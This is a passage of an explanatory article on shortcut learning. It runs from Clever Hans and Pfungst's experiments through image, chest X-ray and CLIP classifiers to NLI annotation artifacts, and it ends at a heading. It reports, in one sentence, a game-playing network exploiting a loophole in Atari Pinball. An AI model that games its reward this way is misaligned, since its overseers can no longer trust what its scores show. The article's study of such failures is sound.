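# Shortcut learning and Clever Hans predictors: right answers for the wrong reasons

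## What was Clever Hans, and what is a shortcut in machine learning?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to get answers right by relying on something their makers did not mean them to use. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when an accidental cue no longer accompanies the right answer. One well-known image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Researchers call a model whose correct answers depend on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard at the start of the twentieth century. The experiments that explained the horse's answers have much the same design as many tests that expose shortcuts in models today.

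### The horse and the commission

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent about four years teaching him something like an elementary-school curriculum, using wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Von Osten rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. By the summer of 1904 he was showing Hans to visitors for free around noon each day. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. If a visitor asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. He also appeared to tell the time, spell, name musical notes and work out the date of the following Friday.

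Suspicions of fraud were hard to sustain because Hans also answered people who had no reason to cheat, sometimes when von Osten was out of sight. The most important of them was Schillings, a zoologist and traveler who arrived as a skeptic but was soon getting right answers from Hans. In September 1904, thirteen people examined the horse in two long sessions. They included the psychologist Carl Stumpf, the director of the Berlin zoo, and a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals. Members watched different parts of von Osten, such as his eyes or his right hand, but found no signal.

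The commission had asked only whether anyone was helping Hans on purpose, and it concluded that no one was. It added that unintentional signs of the familiar kinds also seemed to be ruled out, and it called for a serious investigation. Its report did not say that the horse could think, though much of the public read it that way.

### Pfungst's experiments

Stumpf began that investigation on 13 October 1904 and finished on 29 November. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments.

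In an ordinary performance, the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Hans would tap the right number whether he did the arithmetic or took a cue from someone who knew the answer, so months of successful exhibitions could not show which he was doing. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how Pfungst distinguished between the two explanations by changing one condition at a time.

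Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. The September commission had tried something similar, with an unclear result. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, then von Osten came in and asked for a calculation with it, and Hans mostly tapped the original number back. Pfungst suspected, but wasn't sure, that onlookers who had heard the number were cueing Hans. In his own trials, he showed Hans numerals on cards that no person could see, then repeated the trial with the number known to the questioner. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the sums. He also found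 a written word in a row of placards in all 14 trials where the questioner knew where it hung, but failed all 12 where the questioner didn't.

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or a bad day. Von Osten still maintained that Hans could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer and would then play pranks on him. This explanation is odd, but the results so far don't rule it out, because the good and bad trials differed in whether the questioner knew the answer.

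In the test with large blinders, Hans wore them in every trial and the questioner always knew the answer, so only the horse's view of the questioner changed. He answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not. In 11 more trials, the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. An earlier test used smaller blinders, which Hans strained to see round. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could say whether he had succeeded, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which misleadingly suggested that Hans did not need to see anyone.

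Hans was watching for tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they had in mind, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst tried to confirm this order of events with stopwatches, which worked well for Schillings and for himself but rather poorly for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. He got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count of 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

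Pfungst did not witness the years of lessons and had to reconstruct them, so how Hans learned is less certain. His account is still persuasive, and it will be familiar to anyone who has trained a model. The pins, balls and spoken words varied from lesson to lesson and meant nothing to Hans. The only constant was the movement of his teacher's body at the final tap, and Hans got a carrot when he stopped at that movement. Von Osten sincerely believed that he was teaching arithmetic by rewarding correct answers.

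Even Hans's mistakes encouraged von Osten, because they looked like miscounts. When a questioner's attention slipped, Hans missed by one. Von Osten also never asked a question before reaching it in the curriculum. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had asked for the logarithm of 1000 before teaching logarithms, he would have been amazed to find that Hans had no difficulty with it.

Hans was one horse with unusual training, and Pfungst himself warned against generalizing from him to what animals can or cannot think. The experiments do establish that Hans's correct answers depended on seeing someone who knew them. Animal psychologists drew a practical rule from the case, which Beran (2012) states in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*: someone who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He wrote the article because, a century later,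 he kept finding studies that ignored this rule.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels, such as "horse" or "ship". In machine learning, developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly match those labels, so nobody writes out the rule for choosing a label. Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through successive layers of simple calculations and can contain millions of these adjustable numbers.

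A program could match every training label by memorizing the examples, which would be useless for new photographs. Developers therefore hold back part of their labeled data as a test set and measure how often the trained classifier gets those unseen examples right. Usually they shuffle the whole collection and split it at random. Training and test examples then come from the same source in the same way, and the result is an in-distribution test. (The technical term for such data is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.)

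An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another country or X-rays from another hospital. This difference is called a distribution shift. For Hans, the blinders and the hidden cards were out-of-distribution tests, while another noon exhibition with a questioner who knew the answer and stood in plain view was an in-distribution test.

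### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a classifier had to label images as containing a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned the task and easily labeled new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position rather than their form.

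Location was one of at least three rules that would have worked on the training images. Another was shape, which most people would have in mind, and a third was the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. All of them fit the training data equally well, so the network could not infer from the data alone which one its makers wanted. Other factors, including the network's design, must therefore determine which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

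They sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before. The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel. Within it lie the rules that fit the training data. Some of those rules also pass an in-distribution test, and they form a smaller set. At the center is the intended rule, which continues to work when the test data change in ways that its makers would consider irrelevant. Applied to the toy problem, the scheme comes out like this:

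| Rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | Shapes in new places | Shapes in new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize every training image | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

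The memorizing rule is an extreme case of overfitting, which people often confuse with shortcut learning. An overfitted rule relies on peculiarities of its particular training examples, so it fails on new examples of the same kind, and an ordinary held-out test is designed to catch this. A shortcut passes that test because the accidental cue is also present in the test images. A high score on held-out data is therefore good evidence against overfitting, but it does not show whether the rule uses location, pixel count or shape. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, just as another month of noon exhibitions would not have revealed how Hans got his answers.

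The last two columns show that moving the shapes exposes the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, while changing their size does the reverse. An out-of-distribution test detects a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on, so the tester needs some idea of what that cue might be. The September commission had this problem because it could rule out the signals that a circus manager would recognize, but Hans was using one that the manager did not recognize.

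Shape is the right answer only because the makers intended it, and the mathematics does not favor it. Which rule counts as intended is, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "in the eye of the beholder". If the makers had wanted a device that reports an object's location, location would be the intended feature (the property of the input that they wanted the model to use), and a network that used shape would be taking a shortcut. The makers can state the rule they want for stars and moons, but for most real tasks nobody can write the intended rule down precisely, which is why people turn to learning from examples in the first place. They then have to convey their intention through the examples, which may fit several rules at once.

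The comparison with Hans is now standard in the field. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) open their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, with the horse and write that modern models are "no different". They prefer the term "spurious correlation" for the link between a label and some non-essential feature, such as background or texture, that tends to change when the data change. "No different" is a little strong. Hans's cue gave him the complete answer to any question his questioner could answer, whereas a background or texture usually just makes one label more likely than another. A classifier in use also has no informed person beside it, so its cue has to be in the input. But the two cases are alike in the ways that matter here: someone rewarded correct answers, a cue accompanied those answers, and ordinary testing left the cue in place.

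### Reasons and behavior

When we say a model is right for the wrong reason, "reason" means whatever in the input, or in the model's internal processing, its output causally depends on. Hans stopped at seven because a man moved his head, and the network answered "star" because of the position of some white pixels. These explanations don't assume anything about the motives or experience of a horse or a network.

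A behavioral specification is a requirement about what a system does in response to its inputs, regardless of why it does it. Von Osten's specification was, in effect, that Hans should tap the right answer when asked a question. Hans usually met it in the courtyard when he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

One response is that the specification was too short. Pfungst relied only on the horse's behavior, counting taps as everyone else had, and found conditions in which the count was wrong. If the requirement had included "even when nobody present knows the answer", Hans would have failed it. But somebody has to think of that condition, and thirteen attentive people had already spent two days with the horse without identifying it. The machine learning cases raise the same question of whether it is enough to specify what a system does, or whether the specification must also cover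 why it does it.

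## What did the image classifiers rely on instead of horses and disease?

### The tag on the horse pictures

The horse classifier comes from work on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers on twenty kinds of object, such as people, trains, cars and horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a line of text naming their source. Few people look through a collection that large picture by picture, and for years nobody noticed that these tags were associated with horses.

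Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on this collection. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that classifies an image using summary statistics of many small patches. The other was a neural network that had already learned from other photographs and that the researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) on PASCAL VOC. Both had excellent test scores on horses, so no one could tell from the scores that they worked differently.

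To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers made attribution maps, which are pictures showing how much each part of an input contributed to the output according to a given method. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score.

The division runs backward through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose that a unit in some layer has received 12 points of the score, and that three units in the layer below contributed 1, 2 and 3 to its activity. LRP passes the 12 points down in the same proportions, so the three units receive 2, 4 and 6. A unit that feeds several units above it adds up what it gets from all of them. In symbols, the relevance of unit i is

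R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance that unit j has already received. Repeating the step down to the input gives every pixel a score. There is a version of the rule for Fisher vector classifiers too, which is why the researchers could compare the two programs. (How far one can trust such maps is a separate problem, which comes up later with the other methods of detection.)

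For some horse pictures, the neural network's map was strongest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was strongest in the lower left corner, where the tag was.

A map can only suggest that a classifier depends on a feature, so the researchers also made counterfactual edits, in which they changed one feature of a picture, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether the output changed. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision and left the neural network's virtually unchanged. (One figure caption makes the stronger claim that the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognize the picture as a horse at all.) They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labeled as a car, and its answer switched to horse. The Ferrari edit resembles the trials in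 which Pfungst deliberately moved his head at the wrong number. In both, the experimenter supplied the cue without the thing it normally accompanied, and the answer followed the cue.

These edits show the tag's effect on individual pictures, but not how often the tag determined the classifier's answer. The classifier must also have had other ways of recognizing a horse, because four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag.

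To get a view of the whole collection, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes an LRP map for every picture, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups the ones that resemble each other. A mathematical property of the grouping (a large gap between successive eigenvalues) indicates when the groups are well separated, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier and "horse", SpRAy found four strategies:

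- a horse, usually with a rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- a source tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The tag probably appears twice because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. The popular summary, that the classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag, is true of only some pictures. In others, the classifier used the horse itself or the hurdles, which are arguably another shortcut.

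The study's neural network used the horse and rider, though retellings also tend to describe the tag-reader as a neural network. It did take a shortcut with aeroplanes. The network could only accept square images, so the researchers had to fill in the borders of rectangular photographs. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network partly relied on this border, which was not in the original photographs. When the researchers filled the borders in another way, the network's output changed strongly. They had inspected maps for all twenty classes by hand without spotting this, and only found it when SpRAy grouped the aeroplane maps.

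Neural networks can also learn to rely on the watermark in the horse images. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a Bayesian network, a kind that represents uncertainty about its own adjustable numbers, did so with the same collection. A model's architecture doesn't seem to determine whether it relies on the watermark.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal the reliance on the tag and the padding, or a loophole that a game-playing network exploited in Atari Pinball, which the same article describes. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier that relied on the tag to fail on horses in the real world. This prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from the edits, since they did not separately test the classifier on new photographs without tags.

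### Pneumonia and the hospital

Chest X-rays are a more serious case, because doctors might use a classifier's output to decide which patients need attention first. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems, whose rates of pneumonia differed enormously:

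| Hospital system | X-rays | Labeled as pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

They trained one convolutional network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept Indiana aside as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the scores are for X-rays the networks had not trained on:

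| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network in the bottom row, trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two hospitals' X-rays, but only 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone. Those two lower scores are more informative than the drop to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which people usually quote.

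This is possible because AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one, and in pooled data the two often come from different hospitals. Identifying the hospital then helps a great deal, even if the program cannot read X-rays.

Imagine a program that ignores the image and simply gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Of the 15,868 positive X-rays at these two hospitals, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, or 91.5%. Of the 138,648 negative ones, 110,767 came from NIH, or 79.9%. If we draw one positive and one negative at random, the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of draws, and the program ranks these correctly. In another 25.2%, both come from the same hospital and have the same score, and AUC counts such ties as half. The total is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857, which is the same as averaging the two fractions:

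AUC ≈ (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set, where the proportions are slightly different, and it scored 0.861. That is higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital, even though the rule uses no information about the lungs.

We can work backward from these figures to see where 0.931 came from. About three quarters of the possible pairs in the mixture compare X-rays from different hospitals, and that difference made them easier to rank. Given its scores within each hospital, the network must have ranked roughly 98% of these pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall, compared with about 79% of the pairs from the same hospital.

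Some of this advantage may have been legitimate. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH X-rays are rarely positive, yet it still scored 0.862 on the mixture, perhaps because the Mount Sinai patients were visibly sicker. Training on both hospitals raised the score further, to 0.931. Zech and colleagues think this was probably because the network adjusted its predictions to each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

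The network also did not obviously get worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. It scored 0.815 there, which is no lower than its scores within NIH and Mount Sinai and higher than the Indiana scores of the two networks each trained at a single hospital. A buyer who saw only the 0.931 would have been badly misled about what the network could do, but most retellings describe a somewhat different failure, in which a good detector performs badly after it moves to a new hospital.

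The stronger evidence that the networks exploited the hospital comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled the rates themselves. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided. They trained a network on each group. The column for the hospital alone applies the calculation above to each design:

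| Pneumonia rate (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Hospital alone | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal rates of disease, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its score at the training hospitals went up, whichever one had more cases, but its score in Indiana did not. The five groups had the same size and the same overall rate, so the imbalance probably explains the difference.

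The Indiana scores even went down, which would mean the shortcut displaced some real ability to recognize pneumonia, but I would like a bigger test before believing that.

Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so its scores are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced Mount Sinai group and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. The experiment provides convincing evidence that internal scores were inflated, but only suggestive evidence that external performance suffered.

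Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Maps of the image regions that influenced its decisions highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. These maps show that the token helps identify the hospital. They are also the source of the popular account that a pneumonia detector "looked at the metal token", but nobody in the study removed a token to see whether a pneumonia prediction changed.

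The token wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or image compression could leave traces all over a picture, and these are much harder to crop out than a token.

Using X-rays from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network classified 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department to predict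 it.

Some of the gaps in results between hospitals could also reflect different definitions of pneumonia and different patients. Mount Sinai labeled X-rays more liberally than the other hospitals, counting one as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of its X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. It is also not obvious that a model should always ignore the hospital.

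### COVID-19 and where the pictures came from

In Zech's data, the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis. In many of the datasets researchers assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice to see what the resulting models learned. For Dataset I, they took 408 positive X-rays from an online repository of images from scientific papers and other web pages. The negatives were the 112,120 NIH X-rays, nearly all taken years before the pandemic. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to get the right answer.

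Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 96,270 negatives came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, its 1,596 positives came from the same region's hospital system, and one research team published both. The sources still differed because the positives came from several hospitals and a later period.

The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I, but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the more uniform Spanish data to leave less room for shortcuts.

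DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this fall in performance. Simpler models showed the same fall, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Pictures in journals tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish dataset took its labels from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal. But when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, performance still fell.

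Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, most of which radiologists would not use to look for COVID-19. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they report in detail, putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for that image by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect.

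Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds of disease, apparently because patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way. Unlike Zech's maps of the metal token, these edits were used to test the disease classifier itself, so they show that its output depended on the marker and the shoulder position in the images tested.

The datasets contained real signs of disease as well as easier cues. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect.

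Their most important result, I think, concerns the half of the performance that survived at the new hospitals.

A classifier can still work at a new hospital without detecting disease. Networks tested at hospitals they had not trained on could also identify a patient's sex and tell whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front. Beam direction matters because staff usually take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to get into the standard position. If COVID-19 is correlated with sex or beam direction at both the training and test hospitals, a classifier that relies on either will still pass the test.

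DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They showed that the models used a positioning cue present in both datasets, but they did not measure how much of the performance that carried over to the second dataset depended on it, so "a minority" is an inference. Even so, a model that relies on such a cue could do well at a second hospital, so passing that test does not prove that it detects the disease.

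DeGrave and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, that existing techniques for weakening such associations don't work when disease and source are perfectly associated. Without any positive examples from the negative source, there is no way to separate disease from source using the data.

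These models probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs, including COVID-Net, on a better dataset of 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centers. The AUCs at a separate hospital trust in Leeds ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, whereas many of the original papers had reported more than 0.90. The models scored about the same on held-out images from the training hospitals (0.63 to 0.75), so their performance did not drop much at Leeds. They scored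 lower at a hospital in Spain (0.59 to 0.71).

Shortcuts explain only part of the difference from the original papers. Harkness and colleagues took their labels from laboratory tests, which made the task harder because many infected people have nothing visible on an X-ray. Their models could also still use cues other than disease, since 83% of the positive training images were taken front-to-back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. Cropping the images to the lungs removed written annotations but did not improve overall performance, and tubes and heart monitor wires were still visible in the cropped images.

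### The tank and the husky

Two other stories often accompany these cases. In the older one, an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Versions of the story disagree about the army, the decade and the weather, and nobody seems to have produced the photographs, the network or a report of the experiment. The story is a parable and shouldn't count as evidence, though such a failure could easily happen.

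In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They made it bad on purpose, training it on a small set of photographs picked so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of the classifier's decisions. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review article, describes the classifier as an example of the Clever Hans phenomenon without mentioning that the fault was deliberate. The classifier is fair evidence about whether explanations help people, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts arise by accident.

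### Newer image models

Each classifier described so far learned one task from labeled examples. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge dataset, usually without labels for any particular task, which is called unsupervised learning. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar images should get similar lists. A developer can then train a small classifier on these lists with far fewer labeled examples.

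Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that foundation models trained without labels have shortcuts of their own and pass them on to the classifiers built on them. This happens even though a model that has never seen the label "horse" cannot learn that a tag goes with it. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), gives the details.

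In one test, they returned to COVID-19, using PubMedCLIP. This is a medical version of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They combined NIH X-rays with images from the same online repository that DeGrave and colleagues had used, this time including 193 negative images from the repository as well as 342 positive ones. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's representations got 88.6% right, averaged over the two classes.

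This average hid a large difference between the sources. The classifier made no mistakes on NIH images, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from the repository, or ten of only 25 in the test set. Still, all the false alarms came from the one source where disease and origin did not coincide.

To see why, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. The model correctly represented pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar, but much of the similarity came from written annotations that both images contained.

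*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, traces this reliance on text to the original CLIP. Text in a picture often helps match the picture to its caption, so CLIP's training rewards attention to text, and PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance. Many medical and industrial models could have the same weakness because they are also built on CLIP.

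Kauffmann and colleagues checked for the same thing in ordinary photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of both pictures, which is very close to the horse tag. They built a classifier for eight kinds of truck on each of several models, then put the logo on every test picture, so that it no longer distinguished one kind from another:

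| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching differently cropped versions of the same photograph. This training doesn't particularly reward detecting text, so the logo hardly affected them. They had trouble with fish instead, because many fish pictures include a person, and the models represented the person and little of the fish. Their accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the kinds of fish.

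These losses are much smaller than those in the COVID-19 study. CLIP still identified most of the trucks when its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the logo was one of several influences on its answers. When the researchers removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%.

The researchers also examined a simple factory-inspection detector that flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much from pictures of good products. The detector relied partly on fine pixel-level noise left by a crude method of shrinking the images. When they switched to a better method that smooths the noise away, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring the detector's input removed most of the problem.

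Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the way the models learn than from flaws in the data. The different behavior of CLIP and SimCLR on the same trucks supports this view. But *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a study that compared network designs across four public chest X-ray collections, found none that was consistently robust, and attributed this to the datasets. The two conclusions may be compatible, since one is about training methods and the other is about architectures.

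The same 2026 paper discusses a shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays with the diagnosis also show a drain. A classifier that detects drains will score well, possibly at any hospital, because the treatment is the same everywhere. But it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most, as Zech and colleagues pointed out in 2018. The paper reports that researchers have found similar behavior in several models based on CLIP.

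Classifiers can also use one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that makes a counterfactual edit to the disease itself by adding a single finding to an existing X-ray. A classifier trained on these edited images to correct its shortcuts still reported pneumonia too often when the tool added a lung mass. The classifier also tended to overlook one finding when another was present, probably because each edited training image had gained only one finding.

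Newer models pose the same difficulty as Zech's metal token, because information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against equating presence with use and gives an example from UNI, a foundation model for microscope images of tissue. A classifier could identify the hospital from UNI's representations with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher named Zhang filtered the representations to hide the hospital, that AUC fell to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease classifier therefore seems to have needed very little of the information about the hospital.

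## How did language models pass inference tests without doing the inference?

The cues in the horse photographs and the chest X-rays came from websites, scanners and hospitals, but in text datasets they often come from the people who wrote the examples. An annotation artifact is a pattern that people create when they write or label a dataset's examples, and that reveals the label. The best-documented artifacts are in datasets for natural language inference, a task meant to measure whether a program understands what a sentence implies.

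### How crowd workers wrote the examples

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The right label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

Neural networks need many labeled pairs to learn this task. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015, researchers paid crowd workers, people who do small jobs online, to write the hypotheses for about 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, which was the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI (MNLI) followed in 2018, using much the same procedure but with premises from many kinds of speech and writing.

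One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, print the three hypotheses that go with it:

| Label | Hypothesis | How the writer made it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | By describing the woman and the two men more vaguely |
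| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | By giving her a purpose that the caption doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | By adding "not" |

These are easy ways to get through a repetitive job, and many other workers used them. As a result, vague nouns such as "animal" and "instrument" became signs of entailment, and words like "because", "tall" and "favorite" became signs of a neutral hypothesis. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction. So was "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

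Some of these words predict the label almost perfectly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction" in the data it analyzed. If a caption mentions a boy in a pool, the quickest way to write a false sentence is to say that nobody is in a pool.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They included an example about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one put the pets on a couch.

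### A classifier that never saw the premise

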